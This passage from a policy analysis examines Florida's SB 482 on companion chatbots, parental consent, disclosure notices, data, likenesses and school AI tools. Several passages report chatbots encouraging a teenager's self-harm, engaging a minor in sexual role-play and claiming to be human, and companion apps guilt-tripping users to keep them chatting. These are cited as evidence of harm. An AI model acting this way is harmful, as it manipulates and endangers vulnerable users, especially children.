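The alerts were narrower than the governor had promised. DeSantis said in December that parents would be notified if a child "exhibits concerning behavior" (ClickOrlando, 2025). The bill would have required an alert only when the child made a statement about harming someone. Nothing the chatbot wrote could trigger one, so a parent would not have learned of months of sexual role-play without reading the transcripts. A separate duty to take "reasonable measures" against sexual material harmful to minors was meant to prevent such exchanges.

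The alerts to parents would have been the most useful part of the bill. In Setzer's case, one could have reached Garcia when her son first wrote about suicide. But alerts would have gone only to parents who had consented to the account, and the bill did not require the chatbot to direct a suicidal child to professional help. Hunschofsky's HB 659 required referrals to 988, the national crisis line, and the laws in California and New York also require referrals to crisis services. A referral works even when no parent knows about the account or the parent is asleep, so the two safeguards would have worked better together.

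The bill also treated a platform that let a minor hold an account as having entered into a contract with the child, but it did not specify whether the company's own terms would be part of that contract. This could matter in cases like that of another mother who testified beside Garcia, a Texan identified as Jane Doe. Character.AI argued that her son had accepted a contract at 15 that capped its liability at $100, and the company forced the family's claim into private arbitration, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025).

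### Closing an account

The bill would have given a platform five business days to close a minor's account if the child asked, and ten if the consenting parent asked. The longer deadline for the parent is odd in a bill about parental control, and the Senate's analysts do not explain it.

The third deadline applied when a platform treated an account as a minor's "for purposes of targeting content or advertising" and no parent had consented. The platform had to give the account holder 90 days to dispute the decision, then terminate the account unless the dispute succeeded. The delay would have given adults mistaken for minors time to object, but it would also have let actual minors keep using the chatbot during that period.

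The committee version of the Florida Senate's *CS for SB 482* (2026) would have required a platform, after closing an account, to permanently delete all personal information connected with it unless state or federal law required the company to keep it. This would have protected the child's privacy, but a mother who closed the account in a panic and asked for the transcripts afterward might have found that they no longer existed. Garcia complained that a company had kept her son's words from her, and under this rule some parents would have had to ask quickly to avoid losing their children's transcripts.

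Parents who had never consented had even less control. The bill gave only "the consenting parent or guardian" the right to receive transcripts and request closure of the account. A father who discovered his daughter's secret account would have had to approve it before he gained the right to read its transcripts. He could have told the platform that she was 15, and the company could then hardly have kept the account open without knowingly breaking the law. But the bill set no deadline for acting on his message.

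### A 15-year-old opens an account

If a 15-year-old girl in Florida signed up for a companion app with her real date of birth, the bill would work much as its sponsors intended. The platform would have to refuse her an account until her mother consented. Her mother could then limit her to 45 minutes a day and block use after 9 p.m., and would get an alert if the girl wrote that she wanted to hurt herself. If the girl asked on a Monday to close her account, the platform would have to do so by the following Monday. It would have a week longer if her mother asked instead.

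If a minor had entered a date of birth that made her 19, the platform would have opened the account without notifying her mother, and none of the five controls would have been available. The bill did not require the platform to check her age. The state could have acted only against a "knowing or reckless" violation, and a company that believed a plausible date of birth may not have committed one.

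Two weeks later she mentions tenth grade and her upcoming sixteenth birthday. The company's computers now hold good evidence of her age, but it is unclear whether the company "knows" her age if no employee has read the conversation. A court might find it reckless to ignore such clues, but the bill did not define recklessness or require anyone to look for clues.

Suppose, finally, that the company's advertising system places her among its under-18 users on 1 September. The duty to terminate the account would then apply. She could keep using it for 90 days, until 30 November, and the bill did not require anyone to tell her mother. She could also dispute the termination, but the bill required her to do so "effectively" without specifying what proof of age would be enough.

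The closure rule could have rewarded companies for not learning their users' ages. Because it depended on how a platform sorted its users, it might have applied to a platform that estimated ages in order to show children gentler content, but it would not have applied to one that never sorted users by age. The general ban on accounts without consent would still have covered both, but it would have been harder to enforce against the company with less evidence of its users' ages.

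In January, the Florida Bar's Business Law Section pointed out that the consent rule lacked an age check and proposed adding a "reasonable age verification measure," using wording from the GUARD Act, a bill in the U.S. Senate. Platforms could have used government identification or another commercially reasonable method that reliably determined whether a user was an adult. Senators later rewrote much of the bill but did not add the measure.

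Florida law also had a model for checking ages. A 2024 statute requires websites with a substantial portion of sexual material harmful to minors to verify that visitors are 18 or older. Under one method it sets out, an independent company checks a person's age and may not keep the identifying information afterward. SB 482 used the statute's definition of harmful material but did not include its age check.

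The lack of a reliable age check in SB 482 may have been deliberate, because such a check affects adults as well. Burton's SB 1344 would have required every user to verify their age and frozen all existing accounts on 1 July until the users did so. Most adults would have noticed no change under SB 482.

Martinez argues that the consent rule would in practice have obliged platforms to introduce age verification. That is plausible for a cautious company, since it would need to know which users are children before asking for a parent's consent, but it overstates what the bill required. A less cautious company could have asked for a date of birth and defended itself by saying it did not know a user was a child. The Department of Legal Affairs might have closed this gap through its power to make rules under the bill. It would also have needed a rule on who counts as a parent, since the bill did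 not explain how a platform should confirm that the person giving consent was not the child using a second email address.

### How many teenagers use them, and with what effects

The most widely quoted figure comes from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families. Its July 2025 study found that 72% of American teenagers had tried AI companions and that more than half used them regularly, according to Nolan. The study surveyed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17, and "regularly" meant at least a few times a month.

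The share of teenagers who rely on a purpose-built companion is probably far below the 72% who told Common Sense Media they had tried a companion, though even a tenth of American teenagers would be a couple of million people. In the fall of 2025 the Pew Research Center asked a similar number of teenagers about chatbots of every kind, and 64% said they used them. Only 9% used Character.AI. Companions are a kind of chatbot, so the two surveys must have measured different things. Some of those who told Common Sense Media they had tried a companion had presumably only chatted with a general assistant or played with a character once.

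Neither survey can show how the chatbots affect their users. The most detailed evidence of harm comes from families. Doe told the subcommittee that her son, who has autism, downloaded Character.AI in 2023, when the app store rated it suitable for ages 12 and up. Within months he was having daily panic attacks. He lost 20 pounds and cut his arm open in front of his family. She later found conversations in which the chatbot had encouraged him to mutilate himself and described killing his parents as an understandable response to their limits on his screen time. When she testified, he was living in a residential treatment center.

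Her account is strong evidence that the product could generate dangerous messages and that a disturbed boy received them. It is weaker evidence about teenagers in general, because families go to court over the worst outcomes, and some teenagers may turn to chatbots because they are already unwell. Experts cited by Nolan offer a plausible explanation of the harm, which is that teenagers may struggle to understand the limits of these systems, and that a human-like manner, long conversations and a memory for personal details all encourage attachment. Legislators cannot learn from this explanation how often the harm occurs.

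Even a low rate of suicides linked to companion chatbots would justify passing SB 482. Requiring a parent's consent is a small burden on most families, and suicide is serious enough to justify some inconvenience to many people who are at no risk. An outright ban would require stronger evidence, as would the one power in the bill that could itself do harm.

### Should parents be able to read everything?

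The bill would have given parents the right to copies of every conversation. A teenager who knows that a parent can read everything may stop confiding in the chatbot and then confide in nobody. The danger is greatest when the parent is part of the problem, such as when a girl is trying to describe abuse at home or a gay boy has a hostile family. The bill made no exception for such children. It treated 17-year-olds the same as 8-year-olds, and it did not require platforms to tell children that a parent could read their conversations.

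A parent who approved an existing account could also receive "all past or present interactions", including a year of messages that the child had written believing they were private.

Supporters of access respond that a chatbot is a poor place to seek help. Setzer confided in one and got no help. A chatbot that poses as a psychotherapist has none of a psychotherapist's training or legal duties. The conversations also aren't truly private, since the company keeps them, and Garcia testified that Character.AI used them to train its products. On this view, the bill would only have let parents see conversations the company already had.

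Doe's experience supports the same side. She and her husband had set screen-time limits and parental controls, and their son had no social media accounts, but she learned what was happening only when she found the conversations on his phone.

Both mothers had good reason to want access, but their cases support alerts more strongly than complete transcripts. An alert lets a parent know that a child has mentioned suicide without revealing everything else the child confided. Transcripts are also a clumsy way to catch danger. Garcia cited public reports that Character.AI's users average more than two hours a day on it, and few parents could read that much every evening. Transcripts can, however, reveal a chatbot's own misconduct, such as sexual messages, which the bill's alerts could not. The Legislature could have dealt with most of that by extending the alerts to what the chatbot writes and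 reserving full transcripts for younger children or emergencies.

Alerts may also deter some teenagers from speaking openly once they learn which words trigger a message to a parent. That risk seems acceptable when a life may be at stake, but it is much harder to justify for an ordinary conversation about a breakup.

### What companies offer parents voluntarily

In October 2025, before Leek filed SB 482, Character.AI announced that it would ban users under 18 from "open-ended" chats with its characters and introduced a system for verifying ages. The company was facing several lawsuits at the time. Its ban was stricter than the bill, which would have allowed those chats with a parent's permission. Lawyers for the families told Fortune that they had doubts about how the company would carry out the ban and worried about how a sudden cutoff would affect young users who had become dependent. Earlier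 that year, the company had begun sending parents a weekly summary of how long their children spent on the service and which characters they talked to, but not the messages themselves.

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after Raine's parents sued. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can block use at certain hours, switch off the chatbot's memory and receive an alert if the system detects signs of serious distress. OpenAI adopted something close to two of the bill's five controls, but not the most intrusive one, which would have let parents read the conversations. The weakness is that the teenager has to agree to the link and can later undo it, although ChatGPT then notifies the parent.

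Google lets parents of children under 13 turn its Gemini chatbot on or off through its Family Link service. Meta announced in October 2025 that parents would be able to block their teenagers' private chats with its AI characters. In January 2026, it decided to suspend teenagers' access to the characters while it built a new version.

These measures weaken the claim that children had no protection without SB 482, but companies could withdraw them, and most don't take effect until a parent turns them on. The bill would instead have required a parent's consent before any child whose age the platform knew could open an account. It would have added little protection for children who lied about their age, and Character.AI's age checks went further than the bill required.

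## Notices that the user is talking to a machine

The consent rules would have protected only minors who used companion chatbots, but one of SB 482's notice rules would have covered users of any age and nearly every automated program that deals with the public online.

### The two duties

The broader duty applied to operators, meaning anyone who owned, ran or otherwise made available a bot to people in Florida. Under the text the Florida Senate passed, an operator had to tell users at the start of an interaction, and at least once an hour during it, that they were "not engaging in dialogue with a human counterpart". On a screen, the notice had to be a pop-up or another prominent notification. The bill defined a pop-up as a message that users could clear by responding to it, so a single tap might have been enough to dismiss it. If the device had no screen, the operator had to inform users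 another way, presumably out loud.

The narrower duty applied to companion chatbot platforms and protected only minors. On the same schedule, a platform had to remind minors to take a break and tell them that the chatbot was "artificially generated and not human". The reminder had to appear "by default", which suggests someone could have switched it off, but the bill did not specify who. SB 2-D contained the same two duties, according to the Florida Senate's analysts.

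Only minors would have received break reminders under the bill, though some accounts suggest otherwise. The summary in the Florida Senate's press release *Senate Passes Strong Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) leaves out this limit, as does The Capitolist's *Florida Senate passes AI “Bill of Rights” with new chatbot, child-protection rules* (2026).

### What counted as a bot

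The bill counted an account as a bot if "all or substantially all" of its actions or posts were automated. This wording suits automated social media profiles better than chatbots, but it seems broad enough to cover both. The definition did not mention AI, so a simple scripted program would also have counted.

The only exemption was for bots used solely by employees within a business for its internal operations. A program that both staff and customers used would not have qualified, and a county government's internal help desk probably does not operate "within a business". Companies would have had to notify only users who lived in Florida, not tourists.

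An airline's customer-service program would be a bot if software wrote all or nearly all of its replies. The airline would have to show a notice when a passenger opened the chat window, but few chats would last long enough to require a second one. The definition is harder to apply if an employee takes over. If software sends the first three replies and an employee types the next twenty, a human has written most of the conversation, so the chat may not count as a bot even though the passenger began by talking to one. A cautious airline would show the notice at the start and tell the passenger when the employee joined.

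The company that supplied the airline's software might also count as an operator, because it helps make the bot available. A bakery that put the same program on its website would count too, because the bill set no minimum size for a business.

A voice assistant on a kitchen speaker would often fall outside the companion chatbot rules, but it would still count as a bot and have to speak its notice. The bill did not define "interaction," so it was unclear how often it would have to do so. If every command started a new interaction, a cook who set three timers would hear three times that she was not talking with a human. Treating the whole evening as one interaction would be more sensible. The same problem arises with a teenager who messages a chatbot on and off all day. The Department of Legal Affairs could have settled the question by rule.

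The notice requirement may not have covered telephone calls. The bill defined a user as someone who accesses a website, an app or an online service, which does not obviously describe a patient who calls a clinic and reaches an AI receptionist. Yet a caller who hears a natural voice is probably more likely to mistake an AI for a person than someone typing into a chat window.

With a companion chatbot, both duties could apply at once. Suppose a 14-year-old whose parent has consented talks with one from 7:00 to 10:30 p.m. The platform would have to remind the child at 7:00, 8:00, 9:00 and 10:00 that the chatbot is not human and to take a break. The general notice would also be due at those times, but one message could probably satisfy both duties. California's three-hour interval would have let the platform wait until 10:00 to suggest a break. An adult having the same conversation would get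 four notices that the chatbot was not human, but no reminder to take a break. A 14-year-old who had signed up as a 19-year-old would get the same notices as the adult.

The Appropriations Committee's version of the Florida Senate bill did not let operators replace the hourly notice with a permanent label, which some might have preferred. An operator accused of a violation could still show the department that it provided "persistent and conspicuous identity indicators", which might have helped its case for leniency.

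### The case for telling people

Albritton defended the notices on principle, saying in the Florida Senate's press release that people have "a right to know" whether they are dealing with a human or a machine. He added that it was "not moral" for a computer to advise someone seeking mental health treatment, which he called "a job people do for people". Leek was more concerned about deception. He said companion chatbots could lead "children or vulnerable adults" to believe they were talking to a human, and that parental consent and intermittent reminders would "go a long way" toward making the technology more transparent.

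The bill would have done less than Albritton's example suggests. A notice would have told a depressed man that his adviser was a computer, but the computer could have kept advising him. The bill did not include the ban on AI therapy that DeSantis had proposed.

Leek's concern has some support. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life*, a review of research on human-like technology, warns that chatbots may create "a false illusion of human help" and that people with mental illness may not understand what a chatbot cannot do for them in a crisis. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants revealed more about themselves and felt better supported when researchers led them to believe the chatbot was a person. A company could exploit that effect to collect personal information, and an honest notice at the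 start would make that harder.

The right to know does not depend on such findings. A woman who confides in a friend for weeks and then learns that the friend is software has good reason to feel cheated, even if the conversations helped her. That is a strong argument for the first notice, but it gives little support for a fourth one the same evening, because a user who was told at 7:00 presumably still knows at 10:00. Repeating the notice makes sense only if it changes how people feel or what they do.

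The bill also did not expressly bar a chatbot from claiming to be human between notices. For example, neither duty addressed a chatbot that said at 8:40 that it was a woman named Anna, as long as a pop-up appeared at 9:00. Florida's existing consumer law might have covered such a lie. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) proposes a rule that would cover it, under which an AI system should state clearly that it is an AI whenever a user asks. This rule would help people when they are in doubt without interrupting anyone else. It would not help users who never think to ask, so the opening notice would still be useful.

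### Whether users already know

Most people who use a chatbot probably know what it is. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk briefly with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups. One saw no label, and another saw a card identifying the chatbot as AI before the conversation and a banner throughout it. Afterward, 98 to 99% of participants in every group said they had talked with an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing one.

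The label made no practical difference to the chatbot's influence either. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw one. The two groups also felt about equally warm toward the chatbot.

The third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, which were to argue for the policy and hide the attempt to persuade. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. People became more resistant when they learned what the chatbot had been told to do. Under SB 482, the notices would have told users only that they were talking to a machine. Telling a teenager that an app's designers want her to keep talking might have more effect, but an experiment about politics cannot establish that.

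The experiment is a limited test of the Florida bill. Participants were adults who exchanged only a few messages with the chatbot, so they had little time to become attached to it, and the label stayed on the screen instead of reappearing every hour. They were also online survey takers, whereas Leek was worried about children and vulnerable adults. Still, the result undercuts the idea that ordinary users need frequent reminders because they forget.

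### Whether notices weaken attachment

People can become attached to a chatbot while knowing that it is a machine. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) call this "dual consciousness", according to *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026). The same paper reports that after the developer of the companion app Soulmate shut it down, most users in one study called the loss a death, and some tried to recreate their companions on other services. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) likewise found that people discussing their own use of chatbots gave the conversations emotional significance despite knowing they were artificial.

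The best evidence that a reminder might weaken such bonds comes from Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*. They showed 284 pairs of American parents and children aged 11 to 15 two conversations about a student whose classmates had ignored his or her ideas. In one, the chatbot was warm and promised, "I've got your back no matter what happens." In the other, it gave similar advice in a more neutral tone and mentioned that AI does not experience feelings. The children rated the warm chatbot 3.62 out of 5 for emotional closeness and the neutral one 2.83. The children also found the neutral chatbot less human-like and trusted it less, but their ratings of the two chatbots' helpfulness did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

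This suggests that a chatbot can be less intimate without becoming much less useful. It does not show that the statement about feelings made the difference, since the tone changed as well. The children were also reading someone else's conversation rather than confiding in a chatbot. SB 482 would have required the statement but not the neutral tone, so a chatbot could have promised a girl that it would always be there for her, shown her the required pop-up, and repeated the promise a minute later.

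The children who may have most needed protection were the least drawn to the neutral chatbot. Of the children who preferred one version or liked both equally, 67% chose the warm version and 14% the neutral one. Children who chose the warm version had worse family relationships and more stress and anxiety than those who chose the neutral one. Parents were about twice as likely as children to choose the neutral version, which may help explain why a notice requirement appeals to adults.

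### Whether break reminders work

Nobody appears to have tested a notice that interrupts a chatbot conversation every hour. The nearest comparison is TikTok's screen-time tool, which by default prompted young users after 60 minutes in a day. In the company's own tests, average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024). The bill's reminder could have had a larger effect, because it would have returned every hour and a conversation is different from a stream of videos. But TikTok's result suggests that a message users can dismiss may have little effect.

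Some users may respond to the notices by staying longer. The University of Mississippi's *Efforts to Reduce TikTok Screen Time Often Increase Usage* (2025) summarizes research by Christopher Newman and Emma Galvan on how TikTok users responded to the app's break reminders and time limits. Users who were less skeptical of advertising opened the app more often and used it for longer, while skeptical users largely ignored the reminders. Galvan noted that children tend to be less skeptical than adults, which makes the finding more worrying for a rule about minors. The researchers' explanation was that trusting users rewarded TikTok because it seemed sincere in offering the reminders voluntarily. A company would earn less goodwill for a message that state law required, so the effect may not carry over.

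SB 482's reminder would have appeared without anyone having to turn it on, which would have avoided a common problem with such tools: few minors use them. In *Measuring Risk*, Chapman and Steinberg (2026) reviewed internal documents from lawsuits against Meta and TikTok and found that often fewer than 2% of minors used the companies' safety features, such as break reminders and parental controls. Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use a break feature they had to turn on themselves.

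But companies would still have designed the reminder, and they have reason to make it weak. Chapman and Steinberg report that TikTok's leaders at first required that new screen-time tools reduce use by no more than 5%. SB 482 would have required a "clear and conspicuous" message, so a company could not have hidden it in small gray type, but the message would not have had to be effective.

A companion chatbot could also undo the reminder's effect in its next reply. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used emotional manipulation when a user said goodbye. These tactics, which included making users feel guilty or afraid of missing something, significantly increased engagement. Suppose a boy who thinks of his chatbot as a friend sees the 9:00 reminder and types that he is going to bed. If the chatbot answers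 that it will be lonely without him, he may keep talking despite the reminder. The bill had no rule against such replies, and banning them might have done more to help children leave than another pop-up.

The aim of encouraging breaks is easier to defend than the method. In *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports on a trial with 12,365 French adults. Researchers assigned half of them to hold personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. The chatbot group enjoyed the conversations but ended up lonelier and less satisfied with life, ate more meals alone, and spent less time with friends and family. This is strong evidence that regular personal use can harm some adults, but it does not show whether stopping for ten minutes every hour would prevent that harm.

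Other trials make the evidence less clear. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people for four weeks and varied whether they used text or voice and whether their conversations were personal. Neither choice had a significant effect on loneliness or dependence. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness* reports that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, but lonely people may use it more. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also describes a 21-day trial with 183 people in which word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion.

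### Whether notices could harm isolated users

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued against mandatory reminders in an opinion paper published on 18 February 2026, the day the Appropriations Committee approved SB 482. In the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Laestadius warns that isolated people could "feel even more alone" if told that their one source of support is not human. Campos-Castillo adds that people often confide in a chatbot because they know it is not human and will not judge or tease them. Confiding deepens attachment, so a reminder could strengthen the bond it was supposed to weaken.

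That claim seems to conflict with the experiment Dolan describes, in which people revealed more when they thought the chatbot was human. They could both be true, since a participant in an experiment may open up to someone who seems to understand, while a teenager with an embarrassing secret may prefer a listener that cannot spread it around school.

The gravest risk the two researchers raise is that a reminder could encourage suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the chatbot in its own world. Campos-Castillo says that a young person who died by suicide expressed this wish in a final message. Setzer's last exchange, about coming home to the chatbot, matches her description. But the paper makes an argument and presents no new data, and one message cannot show that a reminder would have made matters worse. It might equally have dispelled the illusion that the chatbot had a world to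 join.

The evidence is too thin to conclude that notices harm isolated users in general, but the risk is serious enough that a law should account for it when setting their timing. Laestadius wants researchers to find out when companies should send reminders and when they should pause them. OpenAI already reminds ChatGPT users to take breaks during long sessions, and it said in *Optimizing ChatGPT* that it would keep adjusting "when and how they show up". SB 482 would have allowed companies to send extra reminders but not to delay one past the hour. If a girl wrote at 8:58 that she wanted to die and a reminder was due at 9:00, the platform would still have had to tell her by then that the chatbot was not human and that she should take a break.

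## The list of rights and the rules on data, likenesses, schools and public contracts

SB 482 took its name from a list of twelve rights, including the right to know whether one is talking to a machine. The list was the most prominent part of the bill but had the least legal force. The rules on personal data, likenesses, schools and public contracts would have bound companies and public bodies, and some were broader than their drafters probably intended.

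### Three versions of the text

The table compares the bill as Leek filed it, the Appropriations Committee's rewrite and the text that the full Senate passed.

| Subject | Filed, December | Committee, February | Senate-passed, March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed rights | Nine | Twelve | Twelve |
| Definition of AI | A system that infers from its input how to generate outputs | A system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals people set | Same as February |
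| Sale or disclosure of personal information | Only if deidentified | Only if deidentified | Only if deidentified, or if federal law specifically authorizes it |
| AI-made likenesses | Consent rule that also binds governments | Consent rule without governments; new exception for AI-made material in news | Same as February |
| AI tools in schools | No rules | Notice, opt-out and parents' access | Same as February, plus limits before grade 6 |
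| Public contracts | Ban and sworn statement | Same as December | Same as December |

SB 2-D matched the March text on these points, judging by the Florida Senate's analysis. The analysis uses the December definition of AI in its paragraph on public contracts, but that is probably a leftover, since the Senate's analysis of the filed bill has the same wording.

### The twelve rights

In the version the Florida Senate passed, residents had the right to:

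- use AI to improve their own lives and other people's, and supervise their children's use of it;
- know whether they are talking to a machine, whether AI companies are collecting their personal or biometric data, and whether political advertisements were made with AI;
- have the law's protection from crimes such as fraud and stalking, and from crimes that involve turning existing images into sexual ones, whether or not the criminal used AI;
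- sue people who use AI to defame them or to exploit their name, image or likeness commercially; and
- prevent companion chatbots from posing as living people or copyrighted characters without written consent, and prevent generative AI from using such characters without it.

The bill then provided that residents could exercise these rights "in accordance with existing law" and that the section created no "new or independent rights or entitlements". A person deceived by a chatbot could not have sued under the list itself, only under another law or another section of the bill that covered the case.

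Most of the rights on the list were backed by existing law or by other sections of the bill. Fraud, stalking and defamation are already unlawful in Florida, whatever tools people use to commit them. Other sections imposed duties that supported parents' right to supervise their children's use of AI and people's right to know whether they are communicating with a machine. The right to sue over the use of one's likeness had its own section.

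Other rights on the list had much less legal support. The right to know about political advertisements covered any made "in whole or in part" with AI, but the 2024 law requires a disclaimer only for certain deceptive depictions of real people, so a candidate's ad with an AI-generated sunset in the background would not have needed one. The bill also did not require AI companies to tell users that they were collecting data. The 2023 Digital Bill of Rights lets consumers ask whether a company is processing their data, but it covers only companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue that also sell a great deal of online advertising, run a large app store or offer a smart speaker. A chatbot company that makes its money from subscriptions would probably not be covered.

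The weakest items were the three about characters and living people. They do not appear in the Florida Senate's text of the bill as Leek filed it, and the Appropriations Committee added them without any rule to enforce them. No section required platforms to block copyrighted characters or set a penalty for allowing them. Copyright owners can already sue under federal law. The list also gave the right concerning copyrighted characters to individual residents, although companies own most famous characters.

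A living person had a slightly stronger case. If a company sold access to a chatbot that used a singer's name, she could have argued that this was commercial use of her name without consent, which Florida law forbids. But that law covers publishing, displaying or otherwise "publicly" using a name, and a private conversation may not qualify.

A plain-language list like this can still help people understand what the law is for, and a judge might consult it when another section is unclear. But a resident who read the phrase "right to prevent" without the limiting clause would have thought she had a power that the bill did not give her.

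### Personal data

The data section's main rule barred an "artificial intelligence technology company" from selling or disclosing users' personal information unless it was deidentified, meaning that nobody could reasonably link it to a particular person or that person's device. A table showing how many Floridians asked a chatbot about insomnia would count as deidentified, but a list of their email addresses would not.

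Companies holding deidentified data would have had four further duties, which the bill took almost word for word from the 2023 law:

- take reasonable measures to ensure that nobody could associate the data with a user;
- keep the data in that form, and never try to reidentify anyone except to test whether the process works;
- bind anyone who receives the data, by contract, to follow the same rules; and
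- have procedures to prevent its accidental release.

These are sensible precautions, because a supposedly anonymous file can often identify someone once a buyer combines it with other records.

The problem with the main rule was how many businesses had to follow it. The bill defined an AI technology company as any business or organization, regardless of size, that makes AI, collects data for use in AI products, or "implements" AI technology. The committee's definition of AI was also very broad, since it did not require a system to learn or infer anything. A program that recommends when a bakery should reorder flour might count as AI, which would make the bakery an AI technology company. Any Floridian who visited the bakery's website would then be a protected "user", even if they never used the program.

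A florist in Orlando who uses AI to suggest bouquets on her website might give a courier a customer's name and telephone number in case nobody is home. The bill did not define personal information, but any ordinary definition would include these details. The florist has disclosed them to another company, and deidentifying them would make them useless to the courier. The bill had no exception for service providers such as couriers, payment companies and data storage firms. It also had no exception for disclosures the customer consented to, so an AI assistant that gave a restaurant its user's name to book a table would have had the same problem.

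Read literally, the ban would have covered a lot of routine sharing. A court would probably have tried to avoid that result, perhaps by holding that a company does not "disclose" information when it gives it to a contractor to carry out the customer's own request. The 2023 law makes that argument harder because it distinguishes outsiders from "processors", who handle data on a company's behalf, and in at least one provision treats disclosure to a processor as acceptable. SB 482 borrowed that law's duties but not this distinction, and a judge might have taken the omission as deliberate. The CCIA's complaint about vague definitions is persuasive here.

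The ban conflicted with the bill's own rules for parents. Those rules would have required a platform to give a consenting parent copies of their child's conversations, which would disclose the child's personal information in identifiable form. A court would almost certainly have applied the specific duty over the general ban, but a careful drafter would have included an exception.

Leek's Florida Senate floor amendment exempted whatever federal law "specifically authorized", but this solved only part of the problem. It would have helped hospitals, for instance, because federal privacy rules let them share records with contractors on certain conditions. A florist who gave a courier a telephone number would still not have been exempt, because federal law does not specifically authorize that, though it does not forbid it. Exempting disclosures that a user requests, and disclosures to contractors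 who use the data only to provide the service, would have fixed most of the problem without weakening the ban on selling data.

Although the ban went too far for florists, it left AI developers free to do much of what worries their users, because it restricted selling and disclosing information but not collecting it or using it within the company. Character.AI could have kept training its products on children's conversations, the practice Garcia described to the U.S. Senate, and a chatbot company could have used what people confided to choose which ads to show them.

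### Names, images and likenesses

Florida law already forbids using a person's name, photograph or "other likeness" for commercial purposes without consent. SB 482 would have added a separate rule for likenesses created through generative AI. A car dealer who used AI to make a video of a local newsreader praising his trucks would have needed her express consent, written or spoken, or the consent of someone she had authorized in writing to license her image.

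The existing words "other likeness" probably cover such a video already, and the new rule carried the same remedies, so it would mainly have settled the question before a court had to. The filed version would have made a larger change by applying the section to governments as well as private parties. A state tourism office could then have been liable for using an AI-made likeness of a celebrity in its advertisements. The committee removed that wording.

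After a person's death, whoever held a written license could have consented to the use of an AI-made likeness. If nobody held one, the surviving spouse or any one of the children could have consented. A son could therefore have licensed an AI version of his father for a commercial even if his mother and sisters objected. The right to sue ends 40 years after the person's death. These rules come from current law, which the bill would have extended to AI-made likenesses.

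Parents are not in that group. If a teenager dies without licensing his image to anyone, his mother apparently cannot sue under this statute when a company puts an AI copy of him in an advertisement. The gap is old, but it is surprising that the bill did not close it, given how much the bill owed to a mother's account of her son's death.

SB 482 may also have made it unclear who could approve an AI-made image of a living child in an advertisement. Under current law, a parent or guardian consents on a minor's behalf. The bill replaced that provision with one covering only the minor children of someone who has died. This was presumably an oversight, since the analysts describe the new provision simply as a clarification.

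News organizations may already use a person's likeness in genuine reports of public interest, as long as they do not use it for advertising. The Florida Senate's committee version added an exception for AI-generated likenesses if the report contained "a clear acknowledgement of speculation regarding the authenticity of the materials". That wording suits a broadcaster who shows a suspicious video of a mayor and tells viewers it may be fake, but not one who commissions an AI reconstruction of a crime and knows it is artificial. The second broadcaster might have relied on the older exception, which does not exclude AI, but a court could have concluded that the Legislature meant AI-made material to meet the stricter test.

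### AI tools in schools

The bill as filed had no rules for schools, but the committee added a section on AI "instructional tools", meaning software that a school gives students for purposes such as tutoring, practice and feedback. The section applied to public and private schools and to providers of the state's free prekindergarten program.

Florida schools were already using such tools. The analysts cite Miami-Dade County's public schools, which provided Google's Gemini to 100,000 high school students and teachers. They also describe a state grant program for AI tutoring in grades 6 to 12 that requires the software to show parents how students use it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Classroom*, a guide to the bill by the law firm Rumberger, concludes that the bill would not have banned AI in classrooms and that schools should expect to revise their vendor contracts and parental notices.

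Before giving a student a login, a school would have had to send the parent a notice that named the tool, explained its purpose and general use, and described how to opt out and how to see the child's account. If a parent opted out, a public school would have had to offer a comparable activity without penalizing the student. Private schools would have had to allow the opt-out but would not have needed to provide an alternative.

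The company running the tool would have had to give parents access to their child's account, either through a read-only login or by answering written requests within 30 days. Neither the company nor the school would have had to keep transcripts beyond its ordinary records, so parents might have seen much less than the complete conversations that companion chatbot platforms would have had to hand over.

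Leek's amendment on 4 March added the limits on AI use before grade 6, and SB 2-D kept them. Younger children could use AI tools only if school staff directed and supervised them, or if the tool provided translation for a child learning English or support for a child with a documented disability. The first exception would have covered nearly all classroom use. A fourth-grade teacher could still have run a lesson with an AI reading tutor, but the school could not have let her students use it alone at home.

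Some products could have fallen outside both the school rules and the consent rules for companion chatbots. The definition of an instructional tool excluded software with human-like features intended to keep a student using it. This exclusion was meant to stop companion chatbots from passing as schoolwork. A multiplication program whose cartoon owl begged children not to leave would therefore not have counted as an instructional tool. If it also remembered nothing about them afterward, it would not have counted as a companion chatbot either.

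### Opting in or opting out

At the Appropriations hearing in February, Grall said it "blows my mind" that a state-funded program would let AI "interact with our youngest children", and she suggested age limits for prekindergarten, the Miami Herald reports. Leek stressed at the same hearing that the rules should not limit AI's usefulness in education.

Grall's Florida Senate amendment would have barred the tools below a set grade and required parents to opt in. According to the Florida Senate's record of amendments, Leek's replacement adopted a grade limit with exceptions but still left parents to opt out.

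Opt-in and opt-out rules differ in practice when parents do not answer. If a school writes to 30 families and ten never reply, those ten children use the tool under an opt-out rule but not under an opt-in rule. Florida uses opt-outs for sex education and for some collection of student data. Russon reports that Grall told senators, "We can't treat this like all of the other opt-outs", because AI tools take in sensitive information about a child and return predictions that can influence the child.

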